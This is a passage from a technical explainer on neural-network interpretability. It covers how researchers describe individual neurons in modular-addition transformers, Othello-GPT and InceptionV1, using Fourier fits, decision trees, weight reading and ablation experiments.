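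They then fitted each neuron's 12,769 activations with a degree-2 polynomial of the waves at a single key frequency k. The polynomial is a weighted sum of a constant, the four waves cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), and products of two of these waves, where w is 2πk/113, so it has at most 15 coefficients. It explained more than 85% of the variance for 433 of the 512 neurons. These neurons are grouped by best-fitting frequency, and the group for frequency 14 has 44 members.

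The particular frequencies are arbitrary. Nanda and colleagues trained the same design from four other random starting points, and each network again used a few waves, but with a different set of frequencies. One used 2, 9 and 19, among others. In He and colleagues' networks, the frequency that comes to dominate a neuron was usually already relatively strong in its random starting weights. The claim that neuron 0 responds at frequency 42 therefore applies to one trained network, though the general claim that neurons respond at a single frequency seems to hold more widely.

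Studies of other networks support the wider claim. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a transformer that adds modulo 59 and finds that one frequency accounts for over 96% of the variance in most neurons' pre-activations. *Assign and Add* (2026) examines a model trained on a more complicated arithmetic task. Across all pairs of numbers, the pre-activations of the model's neuron 70 closely match a formula of frequency 11 from earlier theoretical work.

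### Three pairs that sum to 3

In a network that adds, one might hope to find neurons that each detect a particular sum. A smaller example shows why that description fails. Suppose a network adds modulo 7 and contains this neuron:

ReLU(cos(2πa/7) + cos(2πb/7))

The pairs (1, 2), (0, 3) and (5, 5) all sum to 3 modulo 7, but they produce different activations. For (1, 2), the neuron's activation is 0.62 − 0.22 = 0.40. For (0, 3), it is 1 − 0.90 = 0.10. For (5, 5), both cosines are negative, so ReLU gives 0. Pairs with different sums can also produce the same activation. For example, (1, 5) sums to 6 and gives 0.40, as (1, 2) does.

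The neuron does carry some information about the sum. Averaged over the seven pairs for each sum, its activation is highest when the sum is 0, at 0.64, and lowest when the sum is 3 or 4, at 0.14. But the pairs within each group vary so much that the sum is a poor guide to the activation. R² over all 49 inputs makes the comparison exact:

| Prediction of the neuron's activation | R² |
|---|---|
| The best single value for each sum | 0.11 |
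| A constant plus equal waves in a and b | 0.76 |
| The same, plus the product of the two waves | 0.97 |

Trained networks give a similar figure for the sum a + b. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) measures how much of the variance in a whole layer's activations depends on the sum alone. In 20 ReLU networks that add modulo 31, this share rose from about 0.02 to 0.12 while accuracy on unseen pairs climbed from zero to above 90%. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan point out that the share would be only 2/5 even in an ideal network whose neurons square their inputs, because the rest of the activation depends on a − b, 2a and 2b.

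The difference a − b comes in through a standard identity, which turns a sum of two cosines into a product:

cos(2πa/7) + cos(2πb/7) = 2 cos(π(a + b)/7) cos(π(a − b)/7)

The first cosine on the right depends only on the sum, and the second only on the difference. For (1, 2) they are 0.22 and 0.90, so the activation, which is twice their product, is 0.40. For (0, 3) both cosines are 0.22, so the activation is 0.10. For (5, 5) the second cosine is 1, its maximum, but the first is −0.22. The sum is now 10 instead of 3, and adding 7 shifts the first cosine by half a cycle, which reverses its sign. The product is therefore negative, and ReLU sets the activation to zero.

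### How a group of neurons finds the sum

Other neurons can compensate for what this one misses. Suppose the network has five such neurons, with phases φ of 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288°, each computing ReLU(cos(2πa/7 + φ) + cos(2πb/7 + φ)). Each neuron adds its activation, multiplied by cos(2πc/7 + 2φ), to the logit for every possible answer c.

| Input | 0° | 72° | 144° | 216° | 288° | Logit for 3 | Highest other logit |
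|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 1.79 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| (0, 3) | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| (5, 5) | 0 | 1.72 | 1.51 | 0 | 0 | 1.02 | 0.65 |

The pair (5, 5) activates none of the neurons that fire for the other two pairs, yet 3 gets the highest logit in every row. The same five neurons produce the right answer for all 49 inputs.

Yip and colleagues explain why this works. The difference a − b changes the size of every neuron's pre-activation by the same factor, and the factor's sign makes no difference to the total across the group. What remains inside each ReLU is a wave that depends only on the sum and the neuron's phase. With many evenly spaced phases, adding up the neurons approximates an integral over φ, from −π to π:

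∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a + b − c))

The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer, a + b. Yip and colleagues compare each neuron to one thin rectangle in an estimate of the area under a curve. In their trained network, the phases are roughly evenly spaced, and each output phase is almost exactly double the input phase. The size factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| remains, so the logit for 3 is much lower for (0, 3) than for (5, 5). Researchers distinguish two methods of adding, called Clock and Pizza, mainly by whether this factor remains in the final logits.

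A single neuron is an unreliable guide to the answer. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) calculates that one neuron's contribution to the correct logit has a variance of 0.232 over random inputs. The same calculation gives an average contribution of about 0.14, so the standard deviation, 0.48, is more than three times the average. He and colleagues describe the group of neurons as taking a majority vote, in which the errors cancel because the phases differ. The phases don't have to be evenly spaced. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a network of ReLU neurons with random phases also gives the right sum, with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows.

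Nanda and colleagues' neurons are more complicated than these because two of the network's four attention heads multiply some waves together before the neurons receive them. Combining the neurons still gives a similar result: for each key frequency, Nanda and colleagues found two weighted combinations of the 512 neurons that follow the cosine and sine of the sum. A multiple of the corresponding cosine or sine explains between 93% and 98% of the variance in each combination, but the sum explains only 11% of the variance in the single example neuron.

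One frequency would not be enough to distinguish 113 possible answers. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 gets 99.8% of the right answer's score, because 14 × 8 is 112, almost a full cycle of 113. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer gets −99.0%, so adding the two waves rules it out. An answer that is wrong by 16 scores well at both frequencies but gets −65% at frequency 52. Only the right answer scores highly at all five key frequencies, so it has the highest total when the waves are added.

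### Decision trees for Othello-GPT

A move in Othello is legal only if several conditions hold at once, and waves are poorly suited to describing such rules. Singh and colleagues therefore fitted a decision tree to each neuron. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on the input, in which each answer leads to another test or to a prediction. Their trees had a depth of four, so a tree could make at most 16 different predictions and reached each one in four tests or fewer.

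Each tree could test 320 features of a position, five for each of the 64 squares: three for whether the square was "mine", "theirs" or empty, one for whether the latest move was there, and one for whether that move had flipped the square's disc. Singh and colleagues trained the trees on 6,000 games and required every final prediction to cover at least 50 training examples, to keep a tree from building rules around a handful of positions. One kind of tree predicted the neuron's activation and was scored with R². Another predicted only whether the neuron was "on", defined as above a tenth of its maximum activation.

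The trees did better than two simpler methods, lasso regression and RIPPER. Lasso regression predicts the activation as a weighted sum of features, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. RIPPER learns short if-then rules that predict whether the neuron is on.

An idealised case shows why a weighted sum does badly. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 when three conditions all hold and 0 otherwise, and each condition holds half the time, independently of the others. The best weighted sum of the three conditions explains only 3/7 (43%) of the variance, because it rises by the same amount with each condition that holds, while the neuron's activation stays at 0 until all three do. A decision tree that tests the three conditions in turn explains all of the variance.

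In layer 5, the trees reached an R² above 0.7 for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or about 45%. Layers 5 and 6, which earlier work had linked to choosing legal moves, were easier to describe with rules than the other layers. More data would probably not have raised the count much, because when Singh and colleagues trained yes-or-no trees on 60 to 30,000 games, the number of well-described neurons almost stopped growing at 6,000 games.

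To turn a tree into a readable rule, they took each path that ends in a high predicted activation and joined its tests with "and". If several paths end in high predicted activations, they joined the paths with "or". A path may contain the tests "E2 is not theirs" and "E2 is not empty", which simplify to "E2 is mine". For example, the diagonal rule for C0 is "C0 is empty and D1 is theirs and E2 is mine".

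The neurons below 0.7 may still have describable functions. Singh and colleagues suggest that many of them take part in computations that are spread over several neurons or don't follow rules. But they also acknowledge that a depth-4 tree can miss a rule with five conditions. Such rules are common in Othello. For example, a line that captures three discs needs an empty square, three of the opponent's discs and one of the player's own.

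The list of features also limits what a tree can describe. Researchers who studied Othello-GPT in 2024 found neurons that fire at certain stages of the game, regardless of the players' moves. The move number was not among the 320 features, so a tree could describe such a neuron only indirectly, for example through squares that are usually empty early on.

### Neurons as yes-or-no detectors

The same researchers had used a stricter test, which Singh and colleagues' work extends. The test starts from the rules of Othello instead of rules learned from the activations. Othello has 1,036 board patterns that make a move legal, between 15 and 18 for each square. The researchers counted each neuron as on when its activation exceeded some threshold, and checked whether it was on exactly when the board contained one of a chosen set of patterns.

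Each neuron's F1 score combines precision P and recall R into one number, 2PR/(P + R). Precision drops when the neuron fires and the pattern is absent, and recall drops when the pattern is present and the neuron doesn't fire. An F1 score of 0.99 requires both to be above 98%. Across 60,000 positions, 610 neurons scored above 0.99. In layers 4 to 6, neurons with scores above 0.99 covered 75.2% of all the patterns.

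A neuron that is always on would get a perfect score for a set that includes every pattern, because there is nearly always a legal move somewhere. The researchers ruled this out by considering only sets in which every pattern makes the same square legal. The score still depends only on whether the activation is above the threshold. Two neurons could both score 0.99 even if, while they are on, one has a steady activation and the other's varies widely. R² would count that variation as error unless the rule predicted it.

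The rule about C0, D1 and E2 shows why recall needs checking. It dates from 2023, when a researcher studying neuron 1393 in layer 5 ran the network on 50 games and looked at the 30 positions out of 3,000 where the neuron fired most strongly. In some, D1 was black and E2 white, and in others the colours were reversed. Once the researcher relabelled the discs as "mine" or "theirs" according to whose turn it was, D1 was always "theirs" and E2 always "mine".

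The researcher then plotted the neuron's full range of activations, separating positions with the diagonal pattern from those without it. Nearly all the strong activations came from positions with the pattern, but many positions with the pattern had negative activations, which are possible because Othello-GPT's smoothed ReLU lets slightly negative values through. The pattern therefore seemed necessary for strong firing but not sufficient. The top 30 positions could not have shown that it was insufficient, because the neuron fired in all of them. The researcher thought the neuron might still have a single function and the rule might be missing a condition.

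### Complete tables and sampled games

In the modular-addition table, every value of a occurs with every value of b exactly once. Different waves are therefore uncorrelated, and the variances they explain add up. For the small neuron above, the product of the two waves adds 0.21 to R² whether or not the formula already contains the separate waves. The table also contains every possible input to the network, so the neuron cannot have an unseen second trigger.

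The positions in Othello games have neither advantage. A game has at most 60 moves, according to *From States to Dynamics* (2026), so the 6,000 games used for the trees contain at most 360,000 positions. Neighbouring positions from the same game are also very similar. If a neuron had a second trigger that appeared in one game in a thousand, a test set of 500 games, the size Singh and colleagues used, would contain no example of it about 60% of the time.

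The features of these positions are also correlated. "D1 was just flipped" normally implies "D1 is theirs", because a disc the opponent has just flipped now belongs to the opponent. A new disc has to touch one already on the board, so neighbouring squares tend to fill up together. When two features usually occur together, a tree can test the wrong one and lose little accuracy. Its R² on new games would still be high, because the same correlation holds there.

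Separating such features is harder than redrawing an arc. Changing an early move in a game affects which discs change colour and may make some later moves illegal. The researcher who studied neuron 1393 found no clean way around this and changed only the last move. A better test would search a large collection of games for positions where only one of the two features is present, if enough such positions exist.

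Yip and colleagues point out that a researcher could record the output of a layer of neurons for every input and still have no idea how the layer works. They judge an explanation by how much computation it takes to check, and a complete table of inputs and outputs saves none. Their integral formula does better because it let them bound the layer's errors without running every input.

A formula can also fit well on all inputs even when a rival formula is the correct one. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) generates artificial logits from two different formulas for modular addition and fits each formula to the other's logits. In both cases the wrong formula explains 81% of the variance. Adding the second formula's terms to the first and measuring how much the fit improves is a more informative test. This raises R² by 0.19 for artificial logits made with the second formula, but by at most 0.0012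 for the trained networks, about the same as for random noise, so the second formula doesn't help explain those networks.

### Firing and effect

R² gives the most weight to whatever makes the activation vary most, which may not be what the rest of the network uses. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2. For the small neuron in the example, the x/2 part consists of separate waves in a and b, and only the |x|/2 part combines the two numbers. The separate waves explain 76% of the variance on their own, but in a group of neurons with evenly spaced phases they cancel out and have no effect on the logits.

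He and colleagues tested this on a trained network that adds modulo 23. When they replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which removes the x/2 part, the network still got every answer right. When they replaced it with x alone, accuracy fell to 4%, about chance for 23 possible answers. A formula with only the separate waves would pass the 0.7 threshold that Singh and colleagues used but leave out the only part of the activation that helps the network add.

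Neurons with similar firing patterns can also have different effects. Singh and colleagues looked for the neurons whose firing best matched the condition "the disc on G2 was just flipped". Judging by their outgoing weights, the top two record that G2 now belongs to the opponent, as expected, while the next two have other effects related to G2.

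## Reading the weights into and out of a neuron

The G2 neurons' activations looked alike, so Singh and colleagues needed the outgoing weights to tell the neurons apart. Weights stay the same once training ends, so a researcher can read them without running any inputs. The incoming weights show which earlier units could drive a neuron, and the outgoing weights show which later values it could change. In the toy network, neuron 2 has incoming weights of −1, 1 and −1. The inputs are never negative, so only x₂ can make it fire. Its outgoing weights are −4 and 4, so its firing can only favour class 2. Both conclusions hold for every possible input, including those missing from a dataset.

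A neuron's outgoing weights can also contradict the obvious guess about its effect. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), the study that found 610 board-pattern neurons, reports some in the network's last layer that each fire when a particular move is legal. Their outgoing weights almost all lower that move's logit, though one would expect them to raise it. This can't be seen from an F1 score, even one of 0.99. The researchers suspect it comes from training on random legal moves, where the best prediction gives every legal move the same probability.

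A researcher can interpret the weight between two neurons, though, only after working out what both neurons respond to. Olah, in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, compares a network to computer code in which every variable has lost its definition. *Visualizing Weights* makes a similar point about pictures of raw weights, which may have a neat spatial structure but don't show what the weights do in the larger network.

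### How the curve neurons are wired

Layer 3b is the last of the five layers that Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) catalogue in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*. The first layer consists mostly of colour-contrast detectors and edge detectors. An edge detector there responds only if the edge is in certain places, but it usually has a partner with the opposite weights that covers the places in between. The second layer combines these partners into edge detectors that tolerate small shifts and ignore which side of the edge is darker. The third layer joins short edges into lines and tiny curves, and about a quarter of its neurons are line detectors. Layer 3a has larger but still crude curve detectors, and the curve neurons in layer 3b take their input mainly from these and from line detectors.

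Each curve neuron in 3b receives signals from a five-by-five grid of positions in layer 3a. It therefore has 25 weights for each of the 256 neurons in 3a, or 6,400 in all. As with attribution, researchers get these weights by multiplying two sets together and ignoring the ReLU between them. Olah and colleagues found that when a 3a neuron detects curves of the same orientation as the 3b neuron, the strong positive weights in its grid lie along a curve. The weights around them are close to zero or slightly negative.

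This makes sense because a large curve consists of short pieces placed end to end. The 3a neuron excites the 3b neuron wherever it detects a piece in the right place along the curve. If the 3a neuron prefers a slightly different orientation from the 3b neuron, the weights are often stronger towards the end of the curve that better matches the 3a neuron's orientation.

A 3a neuron that prefers the opposite orientation has negative weights all along the curve. These weights can remove an error made by the earlier layer. Suppose two 3a neurons prefer opposite curves, and each has an activation of 1 for its own curve and 0.3 for the other's. A 3b neuron with a weight of 1 from the first and −1 from the second would have a pre-activation of 0.7 for the first curve and −0.7 for the second, and ReLU would turn the −0.7 into zero. This may be why 3a curve neurons respond weakly to curves facing the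 wrong way, while 3b curve neurons don't respond to them.

The wiring may also explain why straight edges partly excite 3b:379. A straight line matches the curve at some positions, so a neuron wired this way should respond to it weakly. *Curve Detectors*, the 2020 study that tested the neuron with drawn curves, concludes that weak responses to edges and angles follow from how the network detects curves, so on this account they are not evidence of a second function.

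The weights also help to test purity, because any second trigger would have to reach the neuron through them. Olah and colleagues saw no sign in the weights of another cause of firing, but they did not understand what many of the smaller weights do. Those could matter together, since 200 weights of 0.01 can contribute as much as two weights of 1 if the neurons behind them are equally active.

### One pattern, rotated

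The grids for different curve neurons look like rotated copies of one another. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, compared four curve neurons spaced a quarter-turn apart with their counterparts in the earlier layer. In each case, the earlier neuron with the same orientation excites the later one, and the earlier neuron with the opposite orientation inhibits it. The weights lie along a curve that turns with the neurons. They write this as

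W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

where W(a → b) is the grid of weights from neuron a to neuron b, and T replaces each neuron with its rotated counterpart. (The grid on the right also has to be rotated back before the two are compared.) The equation makes a prediction: once a researcher has read the weights of one curve neuron, the rest of the family should follow. This is evidence for the family claim that does not depend on the rotated photographs.

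The match is only approximate. Olah and colleagues chose these four because their weights were clean and their orientations evenly spaced. They warn that one member of a family may be wired slightly differently, which a researcher who read only one member's weights would miss.

They also trained a new network in which half the neurons had to come in sets of 16 rotated copies. It classified images very badly because they had not tried to tune it, but the corresponding layer did learn curve detectors. They had expected the features they had found in families to form there too, so they count this as a successful prediction. It is indirect evidence about the original network, whose weights were not forced to match.

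The outgoing weights depend on position in the same way. Some neurons in layer 4a detect large circles, and others detect what Olah and colleagues call evolutes, arrangements of curves that face away from a central point. Both take input from the curve neurons in 3b. A circle detector needs each orientation of curve on one side of the centre, and an evolute detector needs it on the opposite side. The two would look much the same in a list of connected neurons that left out positions.

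### Weights that inhibit

*Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds* argues that a neuron's wiring can't be fully described as a list of parts, with curves made from lines and circles made from curves, because about half the weights in a typical deep network are negative. Excitation can keep raising a neuron's activation, but after ReLU, inhibition can only lower it to zero. A list of parts therefore omits whatever keeps the neuron from firing the rest of the time.

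One neuron in layer 3a detects black-and-white regions. Nearly all its large incoming weights are negative and come from colour detectors. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* describes its function roughly as "not this colour, nor that colour, nor any other". The weights point directly to the absence of colour, whereas the neuron's top-activating photographs, which would presumably be grey, could suggest a detector of old photographs or stone.

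### From 512 neurons to 113 answers

Outgoing weights are much easier to interpret in the modular-addition network because each output has a known meaning. A neuron affects the logits in two steps. It adds to the network's list of 128 numbers through a table of weights called W_out, and a second table, W_U, turns that list into 113 logits. Both steps involve only multiplying by weights and adding, so the two tables combine into one, the neuron-logit map W_L = W_U W_out, which has a column for each neuron.

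W_L omits the path that bypasses the neurons. To check how much this matters, Nanda and colleagues set that path's contribution to zero. Accuracy did not change. The loss, which is higher when the network gives the right answer less probability, rose from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.1 × 10⁻⁷. This is a large relative increase, but the loss is still tiny compared with the loss of about 4.7 from guessing evenly among the 113 answers.

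Each column of W_L is a list of 113 weights, so the Fourier transform applies to it too. The waves now run over the possible answers c, instead of the inputs a and b. Nanda and colleagues found that ten waves reproduce almost the whole table:

W_L ≈ Σ [cos(w_k c) · u_k + sin(w_k c) · v_k], summed over k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

Here w_k is 2πk/113, and u_k and v_k hold one number per neuron for how strongly that neuron contributes to the wave. Every column is then a mixture of the same ten waves, so the table has a rank of about 10, out of a possible 113.

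The part of W_L that the ten waves don't account for has a norm of less than 0.55% of the whole table's. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so this remainder makes up about 0.003% of that sum. This result covers all 512 neurons, including the 79 that no single-frequency formula fitted well. The column of a neuron with average-sized weights has 4.4% of the table's norm, so if one such neuron contributed only to other frequencies, the remainder would be at least eight times the 0.55% limit. The 79 neurons may mix several key frequencies, but unless their outgoing weights are unusually small, they contribute almost entirely to those five.

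### Checking a fitted frequency

In the columns of the 44 neurons whose activations are best fitted by frequency 14, the only noticeable waves are the cosine and sine of that frequency. Two numbers are therefore enough to describe each neuron's 113 outgoing weights.

The small network that adds modulo 7 shows how to read such a column. The neuron with a phase of 72° has these outgoing weights:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
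|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | −0.81 | −0.96 | −0.39 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.75 | −0.04 |

The transform gives coefficients of −0.81 for the cosine of frequency 1 and −0.59 for the sine, and zero for frequencies 2 and 3. We could conclude that the neuron works at frequency 1 without seeing its activations. The two nonzero coefficients also give the output phase, 144°. In a network that adds this way, the output phase is double the input phase, so the input phase must be 72° or 252°. We can therefore predict the frequency of the neuron's activations and, up to a half-turn, their phase from a single column of weights.

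This is a useful check because the fitted frequency comes from the neuron's activations, which depend on the weights leading into it, while W_L contains only weights leading out. A mistake in fitting the activations would not carry over to W_L. If each neuron's outgoing weights used a key frequency chosen at random, only about nine of the 44 neurons would match their fitted frequency. All 44 match, and Nanda and colleagues found the same agreement in the groups for the other key frequencies.

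Training helps explain the agreement. According to He and colleagues, the frequencies within each neuron compete, and a frequency is more likely to dominate if it starts strong and its phases are well aligned. Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero throughout training, then removes the others.

Researchers can also read a frequency from the incoming weights when the neurons receive the two numbers directly. *Grokking Can Be Steered* splits each neuron's incoming weights into two halves, one for each number, and measures the strength of every frequency in both. These strengths indicated fairly well which frequencies the networks needed. In one set of networks that add modulo 31, keeping only the five weakest of the 15 frequencies reduced accuracy to 10%, while keeping only four chosen at random left it above 20%.

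In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, incoming weights are less informative because attention heads multiply some of the waves before the neurons receive them. This does not affect W_L, and Nanda and colleagues used it to find the key frequencies in the four networks trained from other starting points. Each had three or four. The original network's embedding contains a sixth frequency, but W_L shows that the neurons do not pass it on to the logits.

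### A neuron that marks three squares

Most of Othello-GPT's neurons are too far from the logits for this approach. They read from and add to a list of 512 numbers that the network keeps for each move. The individual numbers have no known meaning, but a linear probe can find a direction that does, such as one for "C4 is mine", which is also a list of 512 numbers. A researcher can multiply this direction entry by entry with a neuron's outgoing weights and add up the products. A large negative total means that when the neuron fires, the probe becomes less likely to classify C4 as mine. The same calculation with the incoming weights shows which board features could make the neuron fire.

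*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a research note from the 2024 project, uses this method on L1N421 (neuron 421 in layer 1, counting from layer 0). The probe directions come from Nanda's post *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. The note starts with a position early in one game, just after A4 was played. After layer 0, the probe gave C4 about equal chances of being mine or theirs. After layer 1, it correctly classified C4 as theirs. The neurons in layer 1 caused the change, and L1N421 contributed the most. Its outgoing weights push B4, C4 and D4 away from "mine".

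This makes sense after a move at A4, which is on the edge of the board, with B4, C4 and D4 in a line from it towards the centre. A disc placed on A4 often captures discs along that line, and captured discs are "theirs" from the next player's point of view.

To find out why L1N421 fired, the author traced its input back to layer 0. Much of it came from L0N260, a neuron that fires when A4 has just been played. A companion note, *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, found what seems to be exactly one such neuron for every square except the four in the centre, which are occupied from the start. A neuron counted if its contribution to "this square is not blank" was over 100 times the layer's average when the square was played, and small at other moves. The author then checked the neurons by hand in 20 games.

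The first version of the rule was therefore "if A4 was just played, mark the squares in line with it as theirs". But playing A4 can capture discs in another direction and leave this line unchanged. In 13 of the 50 games that the author examined, B4 or C4 was not theirs after A4. The neuron's behaviour in those games depended on why:

| After A4 was played | Games | Did L1N421 fire? |
|---|---|---|
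| B4 and C4 were both theirs | 37 | Yes |
| B4 or C4 was mine, and neither was blank | 7 | Yes, wrongly |
| B4 or C4 was blank | 6 | No |

The rule that fits all 50 games is "if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as theirs". D4 needs no check because it is one of the four central squares. The rule describes when the neuron fires and what it adds, but it is wrong as a statement about Othello in seven of the 44 games where the neuron fired.

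### How the neuron stays silent

The author also used the weights to find out how a blank B4 stops L1N421 from firing. The numbers below are contributions to L1N421's pre-activation in the original game and in one where B4 was still blank when A4 was played.

| Source | B4 occupied | B4 blank |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the latest move | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| Attention heads in layer 0 | 1.50 | 0.20 |
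| Neurons in layer 0 | 1.12 | −0.58 |
| Attention heads in layer 1 | −0.08 | −0.30 |
| Total | 3.54 | 0.48 |

(A neuron also adds a constant of its own, which presumably keeps L1N421 off when the total is as low as 0.48.)

L0N260 still excites L1N421 in the second game, but another layer-0 neuron, L0N377, inhibits it more strongly. L0N377 fired in exactly the five games in which B4 was blank when A4 was played. Playing A4 excites L0N377, but if B4 has already been played, three attention heads inhibit it strongly enough to keep it off. In the sixth silent game, C4 was the blank square, and the author expected a similar mechanism but did not look for one.

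L0N377 doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, even for B4. The total falls by 3.06 between the two games, and the layer-0 neurons account for 1.70 of that. Another 1.30 comes from the layer-0 attention heads acting directly on L1N421, a contribution the author did not try to interpret. Two games are too few to tell whether those heads also carry information about B4 or the games differ for some other reason.

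The author estimated that the rule explains 20–25% of the original change to C4. L1N421 produced about 37% of the change, and the signal that A4 had just been played produced about 60% of the neuron's activation. Multiplying these gives roughly 22%. Two other layer-1 neurons, which also mark squares in that line as "theirs", supplied another 30% of the direct contribution from the layer's neurons.

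According to *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, the rule does not hold when the pattern is shifted to other parts of the board. Othello-GPT's design, unlike that of InceptionV1's convolutional layers, does not force it to treat A3 like A4, because its input symbols carry no information about which squares are neighbours. The researchers' best guess is that the network computes the board state from many independent local rules, though they could not exclude a more general method alongside them. L1N421 is consistent with that guess, but it is one neuron, and the note does not establish whether most of the board state is computed by rules like this one.

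### What the weights leave open

A weight has an effect only when its input is active. The strong negative weight between L0N377 and L1N421 made no difference in 45 of the 50 games, and the author noticed it only after finding games where L1N421 stayed inactive. The size of a weight can also mislead, because a weight of 0.1 from a neuron with an activation of 50 contributes as much as a weight of 5 from a neuron with an activation of 1. The diagrams in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* select a neuron's strongest connections by weight alone, so they could omit a small weight from a very active neuron.

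Later layers may also undo what a neuron does. In all seven games where L1N421 fired wrongly, the probe classified the affected squares correctly by layer 4. The outgoing weights correctly described what the neuron added to the list, but not how the network eventually represented the board. W_L avoids this problem because no layers come after the neurons in the modular-addition network. A curve neuron in layer 3b has many layers with their own ReLUs between its output and the class logits, and no single table can replace them.

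Readings of Othello-GPT's weights also depend on the probe. L1N421 marks squares as belonging to the player who has just moved, who may be Black or White, so its outgoing weights would have had no consistent meaning with probes for black and white discs. The probes in the 2024 project were also trained on layer 6, and the researchers acknowledge that probes trained separately for each layer might give somewhat different results. This matters for L1N421, which is five layers earlier.

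Even accurate probes can have directions that overlap. A disc that the opponent has just flipped also belongs to the opponent (labelled "yours"), so a neuron whose outgoing weights match the "flipped" direction will tend to match the "yours" direction too, and vice versa. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, which sorts neurons by the flipping rules they follow, removes from the "flipped" direction whatever it shares with the "yours" direction, so that a neuron that only records who owns a disc no longer appears to record that the disc was flipped. But counting the shared part entirely towards ownership is the researcher's choice, and the weights don't determine it.

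## Switching neurons off and setting their values

A neuron's weights alone can't show how much the output depends on it. To find out, a researcher can change the neuron's activation partway through a run of the network and let the later layers continue from the new value. Researchers call this an intervention.

### Four ways to change an activation

Besides zero and mean ablation, two other interventions are common. Resampling replaces the neuron's activation with its activation on another input. Forcing sets the activation to a value the researcher chooses, often a large one.

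The four can lead to opposite conclusions about the same neuron. The table shows each one applied to neuron 2 of the toy network. That neuron's average activation over the five inputs listed earlier is 1.4.

| Intervention | Value of neuron 2 | Choice for (1, 4, 1) | Choice for (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 for the first input, 0 for the second | Class 2 | Class 1 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | Class 1 | Class 1 |
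| Mean ablation | 1.4 | Class 2 | Class 2 |
| Resampling from (0, 4, 0) | 4 | Class 2 | Class 2 |
| Forcing | 10 | Class 2 | Class 2 |

Zero ablation changes the network's choice only for (1, 4, 1). Mean ablation changes it only for (1, 1, 1), where neuron 2 was not firing. Both inputs give neuron 1 an activation of 3, so the class 1 logit is 3 − 4a₂, and the network chooses class 2 whenever neuron 2 is above 0.75. Zero is below this threshold and the average is above it. With resampling, the result depends on which other input is used. For example, (4, 4, 4) would have supplied 0 instead of 4.

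*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts all these interventions on one scale. For two inputs that should get opposite answers, it defines a dose λ that is 1 when the neuron keeps its own activation, −1 when it is set to its activation on the other input, and 0 halfway between. For (1, 4, 1) paired with (1, 1, 1), setting the neuron to v gives a dose of v − 1. Zero ablation has a dose of −1, which is a complete swap. Mean ablation has a dose of 0.4, so it moves the neuron only 30% of the way to its other value. Resampling from (0, 4, 0) has a dose of 3, which strengthens the signal that the researcher meant to remove.

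### One move, two patterns

Singh and colleagues used zero ablation to test the rules they had fitted to Othello-GPT's neurons. A move at H3 can be legal because of a diagonal line of discs or because of a line along a row or column. If some neurons detect the diagonal, ablating them should make the network less likely to predict H3 when the diagonal makes it legal, and should have much less effect when a row or column does. The second case is the control. It involves the same neurons and the same move, so general damage to the network, or to its handling of H3, would appear in both cases.

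They ran this test for each of the 60 playable squares, using two three-square patterns that make the square legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column. Both patterns were equally far from the four central squares, because discs spread outwards from the centre and patterns at different distances would tend to appear at different stages of the game. They chose at random which pattern was the target and which was the control, so that a general difference between diagonals and rows or columns could not produce the result.

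Next, they searched the fitted rules for neurons that should respond to the target pattern and set them all to zero at once. They did this in positions from 500 test games, first where the target pattern was present and the control pattern absent, then the reverse.

| Effect on the move | Target, 60 squares | Control, 60 squares | Target, 48 squares | Control, 48 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in logit | 1.612 | 0.723 | 1.854 | 0.682 |
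| Average fall in probability | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Probability below 10% of its original value | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Probability below 5% of its original value | 19.1% | 6.2% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| Probability below 1% of its original value | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.76% |

The 48 squares exclude the 12 playable squares nearest the centre, where the results were poorer. Singh and colleagues suggest that those 12 squares share more of their neurons. They excluded these squares after seeing the results, so the figures for all 60 are a better guide to how well the method works overall.

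### Why the ratio varies from two to ten

For the 48 squares, the probability fell twice as much on average in the target positions as in the controls, but it fell below 1% of its original value ten times as often. A fall to 1% requires the logit to drop by about 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100, while the average drop was only 1.9 in the target positions and 0.7 in the controls. The 1% measure therefore counts only unusually large falls, and a moderate difference between two averages can greatly change how many cases lie far above both. The fivefold to tenfold difference given in the paper's summary matches the stricter thresholds for the 48 squares, but every ratio for all 60 squares is below four.

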